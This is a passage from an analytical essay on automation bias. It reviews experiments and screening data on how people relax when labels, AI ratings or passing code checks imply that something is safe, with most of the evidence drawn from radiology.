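Fact-checkers on a large platform review far fewer than a third of false stories. But people who rarely see warnings may also infer less from the absence of one, so the warnings would not necessarily do harm.

Some of this effect reflects sound reasoning. Suppose half of all headlines are false and fact-checkers mark 40% of the false ones. Of every 100 headlines, 80 are then unmarked and 50 of these are true, so an unmarked headline has a 62.5% chance of being true, up from 50%. Pennycook and colleagues use a similar argument to show that a perfectly rational reader could display the effect. Readers make a mistake only if they raise their confidence more than the fact-checkers' coverage justifies, and simple accuracy ratings don't show whether they do.

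The problem disappeared when some true headlines were also marked as verified. People would then have shared 26.9% of the unmarked false headlines, slightly fewer than with no marks. Readers could now see that an unmarked headline had probably not been checked. For a system that rates code or patients, the equivalent would be to show "not assessed" differently from "assessed as low-risk".

Not every experiment has shown an implied truth effect. Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, labelled some headlines "Disputed" or "Rated false" and found no change in how accurate the unlabelled ones seemed. The effect on perceived accuracy in Pennycook's very large first experiment was small, so a smaller study could easily miss it. The effect is probably real but modest, and may depend on how many headlines carry a warning.

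Labels on AI-generated content raise the same concern, since a fake photograph without a label might look more genuine once others are labelled. Research has focused on labelled content. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people thought headlines marked as AI-generated were less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. This shows that readers treated a label about origin as a warning about truth, but it doesn't establish that they treat a missing label as reassurance.

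### Recruiters with better and worse AI

If people take less care as a machine improves, a better machine could lead to worse decisions. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a model in which this happens and tests it on professional recruiters.

In the model, a candidate is either suitable or unsuitable, and an AI gives each one a score s between 0 and 1. The number a describes how precise the AI is. At a = 1 the scores are worthless, and as a grows they approach certainty. If a share p of all candidates is suitable, the probability that a candidate with score s is suitable is

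P = s^(a−1) p ÷ [s^(a−1) p + (1 − s)^(a−1) (1 − p)].

The recruiter can accept the more likely answer or make an effort, C, to find out for certain. A correct decision is worth 1. The effort is worthwhile only when the AI leaves enough doubt, with P between C and 1 − C. The table shows the results when half the candidates are suitable and C is 0.1.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Candidates the recruiter checks | Wrong decisions by the recruiter |
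|---|---|---|
| 50% (a = 1) | 100% | 0% |
| 75% (a = 2) | 80% | 1.0% |
| 87.5% (a = 3) | 41% | 1.6% |
| 97% (a = 5) | 10% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% (a = 10) | 0.3% | 0.03% |

Errors rise and then fall as the AI improves. The recruiter is behaving sensibly throughout, because raising the AI's accuracy from 75% to 87.5% halves the recruiter's effort in exchange for a few more mistakes. An employer who cares more about mistakes than about the recruiter's effort may still prefer the weaker AI. But this assumes that a recruiter who makes an effort is always right. If such a recruiter is sometimes wrong, a worthless AI no longer leads to perfect decisions, and there is less room for a better AI to increase mistakes.

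Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters through a freelance platform and had each of them judge 44 job applications. They were to judge only mathematical ability, which Dell'Acqua knew because the applications came from an international survey that tests adults' skills. Recruiters received their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or one that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and told them how accurate it was. For practice, they judged four applications alone and eight with the AI, learning after each whether they had been right, before judging the 32 applications that formed the main test.

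These are the estimates after leaving out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check:

| AI | Followed its recommendation | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Over 99% accurate | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better of the two imperfect AIs were less accurate because they paid less attention. The difference in correct decisions was one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, recruiters with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a result on the border of statistical significance. This gap could partly reflect recruiters feeling surer of decisions they had spent longer on.

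The effort figures also don't show that the better AI made recruiters careless. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, while those with the 75% AI took 50% longer. The weaker AI apparently made people work harder, though they did not clearly click on more sections of the applications, so they seem to have thought longer about much the same information.

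A bigger problem with the explanation is that these recruiters did poorly mainly because they trusted the AI too little. Recruiters with the 85% AI would have been right about 85% of the time if they had always followed it, but they were right only 74% of the time. Those with the nearly perfect AI also lost about 15 percentage points by overruling it, although Dell'Acqua had told them how good it was.

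The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a recent look back at the experiment, calls the results "clear and striking". That description is too strong for a working paper with about 45 recruiters in each group and no obvious replication. Later research supports parts of the experiment's findings. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, fact-checkers made less effort when the AI was confident, but still trusted it too little. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues found that when an AI was better than people alone, combining the two usually gave worse results than using only the AI. Neither finding suggests that employers should choose a less accurate AI.

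Dell'Acqua's experiment tested reliance on recommendations to interview or reject candidates. It did not test a safety label. The closest thing to one was a recommendation to reject, and the published results don't separate those from recommendations to interview.

### Code that passes its checks

Automated checks often run on the work of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and edit software on their own. A pass is a kind of safety label, but it usually means only that the program behaved correctly in the cases the checks covered.

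Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, examined what people do after such a pass. They asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks each with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the checks fail in two, and had a defect that the checks did not catch in the other two. They told participants beforehand that the checks covered only basic functionality.

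Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond the pass, such as running the code or asking the agent to look over it again.

One task shows why that often didn't help. The program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal it, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge.

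In 23 cases participants did only general checks of this uninformative kind. In 40 they tested something related to the task's requirements, and in 35 of those they produced evidence of the defect. In five of those 35 cases they failed to see what the evidence meant, in four they saw the defect but did not manage to fix it, and in the remaining 26 they fixed it. Two other successful repairs came from people who found the defect without a targeted test.

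This is a problem for the search model, which measures care in minutes. Repeating a test that contains no refund will never find a refund bug, no matter how much time someone spends. Participants who resolved a defect spent more time on the task than those who didn't (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), but some of that time went to making the repair.

In the second half, after seeing how their first three solutions had turned out, participants fixed 51% of hidden defects, up from 28%. They chose more relevant tests and understood the results better, but did not check more often. There was also a sign of the drift that Parasuraman and Manzey describe. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so this is only a hint that one success is enough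 to undo the effect of a warning.

Every participant saw the checks pass, so we cannot know from this experiment whether they would have found more defects without that reassurance. Some would have struggled anyway, since beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, and the rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. The risk remaining after a pass was also extreme, because about half the code that passed was faulty. The results are therefore weak evidence that the pass itself made participants less careful, though they are good evidence that people misjudge what a pass means.

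Professional developers describe similar habits. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Developers rarely watched an agent while it ran. When they reviewed its work, many treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or assumed that an agent with a good plan had followed it. They skimmed for anything odd, and tended to trust the agent most on subjects they knew least about. One developer had shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month before.

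Several developers recognised that this approach is only as good as the tests. One was willing to treat the code as a "complete black box" provided that people took full responsibility for the test cases. Others read every line when the code was going into a larger system but checked prototypes less carefully, which is the best policy under the search model when mistakes do little harm. Interviews can't establish how often these practices let a defect through.

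A numerical risk score on each code change would be closer to the labels on mammograms. Companies have built such scores, and research on them has mostly measured how well they predict which changes will cause trouble. In 2025 Meta reported that such a score had let its engineers release more than 10,000 changes during a sensitive period when it would previously have frozen most work, with little effect on its services. This suggests the score identified safe changes fairly well. Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing how the scores affect reviewers by showing some of them a faulty change with a low score and others the same change without one.

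## Experiments with clinicians shown a false all-clear

Researchers have come closer to such an experiment with radiologists, who read the same scans with and without a computer's verdict, including scans on which the computer missed a cancer. The radiologists usually missed more of those cancers when they saw the verdict, but how many more depends heavily on how the researchers chose the scans.

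### Mammograms without marks

The oldest of these experiments used R2 ImageChecker, a program that marked suspicious spots on a printed copy of a mammogram. It raised many false alarms, averaging about two marks per woman. In a British trial, 50 people who read mammograms professionally went through 180 cases with and without the program. The program made no significant difference to how many cancers they found or how many healthy women they recalled for tests. But it missed only about 16 cancers in that trial, too few to study what happens when it fails.

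In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) put together a harder set of 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. The program missed 20 of these cancers. It left nine completely unmarked, which is an implicit all-clear, and marked only the wrong places on the other 11. Twenty readers from the trial went through the set with the program's output and recalled only 52% of the women with cancer. The researchers could not tell whether the program had misled the readers or the cancers were unusually hard to see, so they had 19 other people read the same films without the program.

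| Share of correct decisions | With the program | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers marked only in the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers left unmarked | 21% | 46% |
| 12 healthy cases with marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 healthy cases left unmarked | 94% | 88% |

On the unmarked cancers, readers with the program were right less than half as often as readers without it. But the researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. One group may therefore have been more reluctant to recall women. One sign of this is that readers with the program also did 9 percentage points worse on the cancers it had marked correctly, where the marks should have helped if anything. That gap could be chance, but if it reflects a general difference between the groups, the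 missing marks can account for only about 16 of the 25 points on unmarked cancers.

The threshold formula that Wiczorek and colleagues used gives a similar result. Based on the group averages, the threshold for recalling a woman was 0.31 higher with the program than without it on films with wrong marks, and 0.54 higher on unmarked films. The difference z(H) − z(F), which measures how well readers told cancers from healthy cases, was about the same in both groups on films with wrong marks, but on unmarked films it was 0.75 with the program and 1.07 without. So the missing marks seem to have also made readers worse at telling cancers from healthy cases, as one would expect if they stopped searching early. With nine cancers, this evidence is only suggestive.

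Six experienced readers looked at the 30 cancers again, knowing where they were, and the researchers concluded from their answers that six of the cancers were probably invisible on film. Excluding those six left five unmarked cancers, on which readers made the right decision 33% of the time with the program and 54% without it.

The readers also had good reason to trust unmarked films more than was warranted in this set. In the earlier trial, each set of 60 had one or two unmarked cancers and 6 to 11 unmarked healthy cases, so between 8% and 25% of unmarked films had cancer. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked films did, or a third. The researchers hid this change from the readers. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire, five thought the marks were more useful than before because there were fewer distracting ones. The experiment is therefore a good test of what happens when a label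 gets worse without users being told, but a weaker test of whether people relax too much when they know the label's quality.

### Good readers have more to lose

In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (2013), Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues avoided comparing different groups of readers by using data from the original trial, in which the same 50 people had read every case with and without the program, in random order. They ranked readers by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, where specificity is the share of healthy women a reader correctly clears. They ranked cancers by how many readers had missed them without the program.

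With the program, the 44 less able readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers. The six best readers found 14.5 points fewer (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7) of the 15 hardest cancers, most of which the program had missed. That is about 32 more correct decisions out of 1,980 for the first group and 13 fewer out of 90 for the second, which helps explain why the trial showed no overall effect.

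The researchers chose these cut-offs after looking at the data, so the exact figures are unreliable. But the pattern makes sense, because a false all-clear can only make readers miss cancers they would have spotted unaided, and it is mostly the best readers who would spot the hardest ones.

The reassurance also did some good in the trial. Readers who had been unsure about a healthy woman when working without the program tended to move towards the correct decision when they used it. Alberdi and colleagues think the absence of marks reassured them, even though its makers intended the program only to draw attention to possible cancers.

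### The word "normal" on an X-ray

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested an explicit safety label. Six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, half of them from people with lung cancer, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. They did this four times, at least a month apart, the first time without help. The other three times, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of each X-ray, and the experimenter read it aloud.

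The radiologists believed they were testing several AI systems, but one of the researchers had chosen all the verdicts. Of the 90 verdicts, 78 were right, four marked a cancer as normal and eight marked a healthy patient as abnormal. In two of the sessions with AI, the experimenter said the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another the experimenter said they would be deleted. In one of the first two, a box also showed the suspicious area on X-rays marked abnormal.

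| | Missed cancers, of the 4 called normal | False alarms, of the 8 healthy patients called abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Since the same people read the same X-rays, differences between readers cannot explain these results. The increase in missed cancers was statistically significant in all three sessions with AI, but its size is much less certain. The researchers excluded one radiologist who had seen through the cover story, so each figure for missed cancers is based on 20 decisions, made by five people on four X-rays. The percentages are estimates from a statistical model, so they are not multiples of 5%. The highest, 33.0%, has a 95% confidence interval of 21.5% to 46.9%.

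Bernstein and colleagues expected radiologists to be more reluctant to contradict an AI result that stays on file, because a lawyer could find it later. The difference in missed cancers between kept and deleted results could easily be chance (p = 0.13). The difference in false alarms was smaller but statistically significant (p = 0.03). Nobody in the experiment could be sued, so the effect might be larger in a hospital.

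The result for the boxes is harder to interpret. Radiologists missed fewer of the four cancers when the AI drew boxes (p = 0.04), even though it had called those four X-rays normal and drawn no boxes on them. The researchers suggest that boxes on the abnormal X-rays saved effort, leaving more attention for the others. But practice could explain the improvement just as well, because the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the X-rays for the fourth time.

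When the AI was right, radiologists were more accurate than without it. The experiment shows that a false "normal" can make radiologists miss cancers they would otherwise have caught, but not that they did worse across all 90 X-rays.

### Where readers look

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of ten British breast-screening readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Eye tracking can help distinguish a reader who never looked at a cancer from one who saw it but didn't report it. The readers read 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas and scored them out of 100. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

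On these cancers, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' explanation, "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". That is probably part of the reason readers found little more than half as many of these cancers with AI, but a 6% drop in the fixation rate seems too small to explain all of it. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless.

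The results for healthy women also suggest a higher threshold for recall. On 14 healthy cases where the AI wrongly marked something, readers correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the word "Abnormal" caused false alarms. The AI's scores may explain the difference. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy mammogram with three marks, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something on it for recall without AI, but two did with it. A low score next to a suspicious area may work as a safety label for that area. However, the readers always had the AI in the second round, so they could also have become less inclined to recall women for other reasons.

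AI marks can lead people to look at more of an image or less of it. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes around possible lumps. When a box was in the right place, the radiologists spent 4.9 seconds longer on the X-ray and looked at 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. Hall (2025) reports a study of 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms in which AI made readers look longer at the lesions, with no change in sensitivity or reading time. Matsumoto and colleagues add that the readers in that study looked at less of the rest of the breast.

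Matsumoto and colleagues report how often each of three radiologists was right about 12 X-rays that had a lump but no box. Two did slightly better on these in the session with boxes. The third found 8 of the 12 lumps in the session without boxes and only 2 in the session with them. The eye-tracking results don't cover false all-clears, because the researchers analysed eye movements only for correct boxes.

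That radiologist followed the boxes, or their absence, on 95% of all X-rays, yet with the boxes, sensitivity over all 120 lumps rose from 79% to 81% and specificity rose from 63% to 82%. Someone's overall results can therefore improve even when they rely on the AI almost completely and miss nearly everything that it misses. Three people are too few to say how common this is.

### Wrong ratings and missing alerts

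Radiologists rate mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, where higher numbers mean cancer is more likely. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings from a supposed AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
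|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures combine ratings that were too high with ratings that were too low, so they do not measure the effect of a false all-clear. When the AI's rating was too high, inexperienced radiologists followed it significantly more than the other two groups did. Their average bias score was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced and 1.2 for very experienced radiologists. These are commission errors, and experience may not protect equally well against a rating that is too low, especially as the best readers in the British trial were most at risk of doing worse.

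Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* mentions a more basic problem: nobody read the mammograms without AI. If the 12 with wrong ratings were harder than the rest, the radiologists would have done worse on them anyway. A fall from 80% to 20% is probably too large for difficulty alone to explain, but the experiment can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of the wrong ratings.

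Inexperienced radiologists rated the AI's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at two out of ten. Deferring to the AI is reasonable for someone who believes that. Doctors also defer to human advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI.

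Prescribing software implicitly labels a prescription safe when it raises no alert. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), David Lyell and colleagues had 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree prescribe drugs for fictional patients in a simulated system. When the system failed to flag an error, the share of students who missed it was higher than with no decision support, by 33 percentage points in simple cases and 27 points in complex ones.

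Correct alerts reduced missed errors by more than false all-clears increased them, by 38 percentage points in simple cases and 39 in complex ones. If these effects held regardless of how many errors the system caught, it would have to catch only about 47% of errors in simple cases and 41% in complex ones for students to miss fewer overall than without it. This fits the break-even calculation for 10,000 items. Practising doctors may trust such a system less than students do, but they also have less time to check it.

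### When one all-clear in four is wrong

Nearly all these experiments used a far higher share of sick patients than a clinic would see. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) examined how this affects radiologists. The study used 758 mammograms from Swedish screening, half from women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists, two of whom co-wrote the paper, divided the mammograms so that two of them read each one independently, and then discussed any that either had flagged. Six weeks later they repeated this with a commercial AI system.

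| | Cancers found | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists in the original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed, a net loss of 23. They also recalled 53 healthy women instead of 124, and took 13 seconds per case instead of 21. Individual readers changed 168 verdicts from suspicious to clear and six the other way, and 57 of the 168 changes were for women who had cancer. Readers dropped their suspicions more readily when the signs were subtle, such as a slight asymmetry, than when they saw calcium deposits.

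With the AI, the radiologists found fewer of the cancers but became better at telling cancers from healthy cases, as z(H) − z(F) rose from 1.33 to 1.75. The AI also raised their threshold for recalling a woman from −0.2 to 0.2, part of the way back to the threshold of about 0.9 in the original screening of the same images. The radiologists in the study were probably much readier to recall women because they had noticed how common cancer was, though they also lacked earlier images and knew that their decisions would not harm any patient.

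The researchers had set the AI to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. It cleared 482 of the 758 women, but 118 of them had cancer, so 24% of the all-clears were wrong. With the same error rates and a cancer prevalence of 1%, about 0.3% would be wrong. The radiologists did not know the prevalence, and relied on all-clears that were about 75 times as likely to be wrong as they would be in a screening programme. This is a serious problem in general with test sets that are enriched with cancer cases.

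### Test sets and real patients

The table compares the experiments that report how people did on cancers or lumps that the computer had cleared or failed to mark.

| Experiment | Share of all cases with disease | Share of all-clears that were wrong | Share of these cancers or lumps missed without the computer | Share missed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues | 50% | 33% | 54% | 79% |
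| Bernstein and colleagues | 50% | 10% | 3% | 21–33% |
| Taib and colleagues | 67% | Up to 70% | 29% | 61% |
| Matsumoto and colleagues | 67% | 20% | 44% | 53% |

The 70% figure assumes that the AI in Taib and colleagues' experiment marked nothing on the 14 cancers it missed. In that case, 14 of the 20 unmarked cases had cancer, and a reader would have been right to treat the absence of marks as a warning. In the German screening programme, by comparison, doctors confirmed cancer in about 0.02% of the scans tagged "normal".

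Sánchez concludes that Dratsch's experiment with false ratings and Taib's with missed cancers establish that radiologists are susceptible, but don't give a realistic size for the effect. That seems right, and it applies to the other experiments too. An enriched set probably exaggerates how far an all-clear raises a reader's threshold for recall. Readers who have become quick to recall everyone can cut their recalls a great deal, whereas radiologists in ordinary screening already clear about 98% of healthy women.

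Sham systems can exaggerate the harm in another way. Without AI, Bernstein and colleagues' radiologists almost never missed the four cancers that the researchers later labelled normal, so these must have been fairly easy to see. A real AI system would more often miss faint cancers. Many of these a person would miss too, so a false all-clear does less harm in those cases.

Other features of the experiments make the effect look smaller than it might be in practice. The participants knew researchers were watching, and many of the radiologists in Bernstein and colleagues' study took part on days without clinical work, when they were probably less tired than usual. Cancers were also common enough to keep participants alert, unlike the rare targets in Wolfe's experiments.

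The experiments were also too short to show what happens after months of correct all-clears. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who look for growths in the bowel with a camera. They found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so this is only an early sign that relying on AI could make people less careful, or less skilled, when they work without it.

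Older software could make the effect look larger or smaller than it would be with a modern system. In the British trial, R2 ImageChecker put false marks on most of the healthy cases, so a film with no marks stood out and may have been unusually reassuring. But readers could also have learned from the many false marks to ignore the software. A modern system leaves most healthy cases unmarked, so each all-clear is less noticeable, but people have more reason to trust it because the system is right more often.

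Even the largest fall in the table would not necessarily increase the total number of missed cancers. In the example of 10,000 items, the AI labels 7 of 100 faulty items safe. If a reader's sensitivity on those seven fell by 32 percentage points, as it did in Taib and colleagues' experiment, the reader would miss about two more faults. A rise in sensitivity of 2.4 points on the other 93 would offset that. If the AI had labelled 30 faulty items safe, the reader would miss almost ten more, and it would take a rise of about 14 points on the other 70 to offset them. In the MASAI trial, radiologists with AI found more cancers overall than those without it.

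No published experiment seems to have measured the effect of a "normal" label at a realistic error rate by showing the label to some radiologists and hiding it from others reading the same scans. The main obstacle is the number of scans needed. At the German rate of one cancer per 5,800 scans tagged normal, radiologists would have to read about 116,000 tagged scans to see 20 false all-clears, the number of decisions behind each of Bernstein and colleagues' figures for missed cancers.

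## Breast screening programmes that label mammograms low-risk

Germany's screening programme has produced 262,055 tagged scans, more than twice as many as such an experiment would need. Nobody hid the tags at random, so the programme can't replace the experiment. But the patients and cancer rates were real, and the published counts allow a rough comparison between tagged scans that radiologists read with the AI software and those they read without it.

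### Recall, double reading and interval cancers

For every 1,000 women in the German study, radiologists discussed the scans of 118 at a consensus conference and recalled 42 for further tests, such as an ultrasound. About ten of these women had a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a sample of tissue, and six turned out to have cancer.

A second reader helps prevent false alarms as well as misses. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers in the English NHS* covers 401,682 women whose scans two people read independently. Among women who had been screened before, the first reader wanted to recall 3.9% and the second 3.6%. After arbitration, the programme recalled 3.0%.

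Double reading also makes carelessness harder to detect. If two readers each find 80% of cancers and their misses are independent, the pair misses 4%. If a low-risk label cuts one reader's sensitivity to 40%, the pair misses 12%, and if it does so for both, they miss 36%. A single reader with 40% sensitivity would miss 60%. Real readers tend to miss the same faint cancers, so pairs do somewhat worse than this.

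Missed cancers are found only later, so researchers wait and count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. A programme's sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers and the interval cancers combined.

An interval cancer is not necessarily a mistake, because some tumours grow quickly and others don't show up on a mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked back at the scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer on 31% of them. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a review of 46 cases from three-dimensional screening, radiologists classed 17% as misses and 41% as truly clear, and found minor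 signs on the rest. Both studies may overstate the share of misses, because a cancer is easier to see when you know it is there.

### Germany's tags and alerts

The German study, PRAIM, compared women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer with women for whom neither did. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for which radiologists read each scan and whether the AI had rated it normal. They estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI viewer and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the viewer and 38.3 without it.

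More than half of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to a milk duct. Some of these cases would never have harmed the woman, so finding them is less clearly a benefit than finding invasive cancers.

The researchers adjusted their results to account for radiologists choosing a viewer according to the tag. To check that the adjustments worked, they ran a placebo comparison in which the AI should have made no difference. They found a difference of 0.8%, with a confidence interval from −9.9% to 11.6%. This is reassuring, but the main result could still be biased by several percentage points. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which sells the software.

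Most of the gain seems to have come from the alerts on suspicious scans, which Vara calls the safety net. Radiologists saw an alert for 2,233 women and changed their minds about 1,077. They recalled 541 of those, and 204 had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, which may be slightly too strong because the other radiologist could have flagged some of the same scans.

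The safety net offers little protection against a wrong "normal" tag, because it responds to the 1.5% of scans that the AI rates most suspicious. The AI has rated a scan tagged "normal" as unsuspicious, so only the radiologists could catch a cancer on it.

### Sixteen seconds per scan

Radiologists using the AI viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on a scan tagged "normal", 30 seconds on an unclassified one and 99 seconds on one in the safety-net category. A few scans took much longer than the rest, which raised the mean to 39 seconds for scans tagged "normal" and 67 seconds for all others.

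The researchers could not measure reading times in the other viewers, so nobody knows how long the tagged scans would have taken without the tag. Scans with nothing suspicious on them are probably quicker to read anyway. If radiologists would have spent 20 seconds on those scans without the tag, the tag saved them 4 seconds rather than 14.

Reading tagged scans somewhat faster also makes sense. At the average reading times, a pair of radiologists would spend about 170 hours on tagged scans for each cancer they found, compared with 2.4 hours on the other scans. The tag is meant to make radiologists treat the two groups differently, so the short reading times don't show that anyone was complacent.

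### Cancers found on tagged scans

The AI rated every scan in the study, including those that both radiologists read in another viewer, which makes it possible to compare what radiologists found on "normal" scans with and without the AI viewer. Eisemann and colleagues did not make this comparison. The rates in the table come from their raw counts, without the adjustments used in their main results.

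| Scans the AI rated "normal" | At least one radiologist used the AI viewer | Neither did |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scans | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Woman recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Radiologists using the AI viewer found 20 cancers on these scans, but would have found 36 at the other group's rate. The rate with the AI viewer was 0.55 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to 1.00. This result is borderline, and chance could explain the difference.

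Even if the tags caused the whole difference, it was small compared with the benefit of the safety-net alerts. The difference was sixteen cancers among the 260,739 women in the AI group, or 0.06 per 1,000, while the alerts added about 0.78 per 1,000. At the top of the confidence interval, the loss would be about 0.13 per 1,000, a sixth of what the alerts added.

Carelessness probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because detection would have had to fall further than it did in most of the experiments with false all-clears. For 59% of the women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer, and the other did not see the AI's results. Suppose the same share applied to tagged scans, and each radiologist would find 80% of these cancers unaided. To produce a difference this large, the radiologists who saw the tag would have had to find only about 7% of them. If both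 radiologists had always used the AI viewer for tagged scans, a fall from 80% to 32% would be enough. The fall needed is probably somewhere between these two.

The "normal" tag may have made radiologists less suspicious. The AI group and the other group referred almost the same share of tagged scans to consensus conferences, but the AI group referred 23.0% of untagged scans, compared with 17.6% in the other group. The safety net explains only about one percentage point of that difference, so the AI group probably included more radiologists who refer women readily. One would expect those radiologists to refer more of the tagged scans too.

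The choice of viewer could produce the same pattern. A radiologist who noticed something odd on a tagged scan had good reasons to open it in the other viewer. For part of the study, the AI viewer could not enlarge all four images at once, and notes were easier to show at a consensus conference if everyone had used the same software. If radiologists switched viewers for these scans, they moved some suspicious scans out of the AI group, which would make the tags look more harmful than they were.

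The difference in biopsies is less likely to be due to chance, because there were 168 biopsies. Women with tagged scans in the AI group were slightly more likely to be recalled but a third less likely to have a biopsy, so their findings must have looked less worrying on closer examination. Either radiologists recalled the wrong women more often when they saw the tag, or fewer of these women had something to find. My guess is that the tags had a small effect and selection explains much of the rest, but we can't separate the two using these counts.

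Data on interval cancers would help settle this. If radiologists missed more cancers on tagged scans when they saw the tag, more of those women should have had a diagnosis within the next few years. Eisemann and colleagues planned to follow the women for two to three years. The University of Lübeck's *PRAIM* project page lists April 2025 as the expected end of the study, but the researchers don't seem to have published results on interval cancers yet.

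### Sweden's randomised trial

The Swedish MASAI trial did not let radiologists choose which scans to read with AI. A computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Before each session, radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's scans they would read.

In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The makers had calibrated the program to give each score to about a tenth of scans, but only 7.2% got a 10. Radiologists saw the score before they opened the scan. For scores of 8 and above, they could also display the program's marks on suspicious areas after first looking at the scan without them.

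| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

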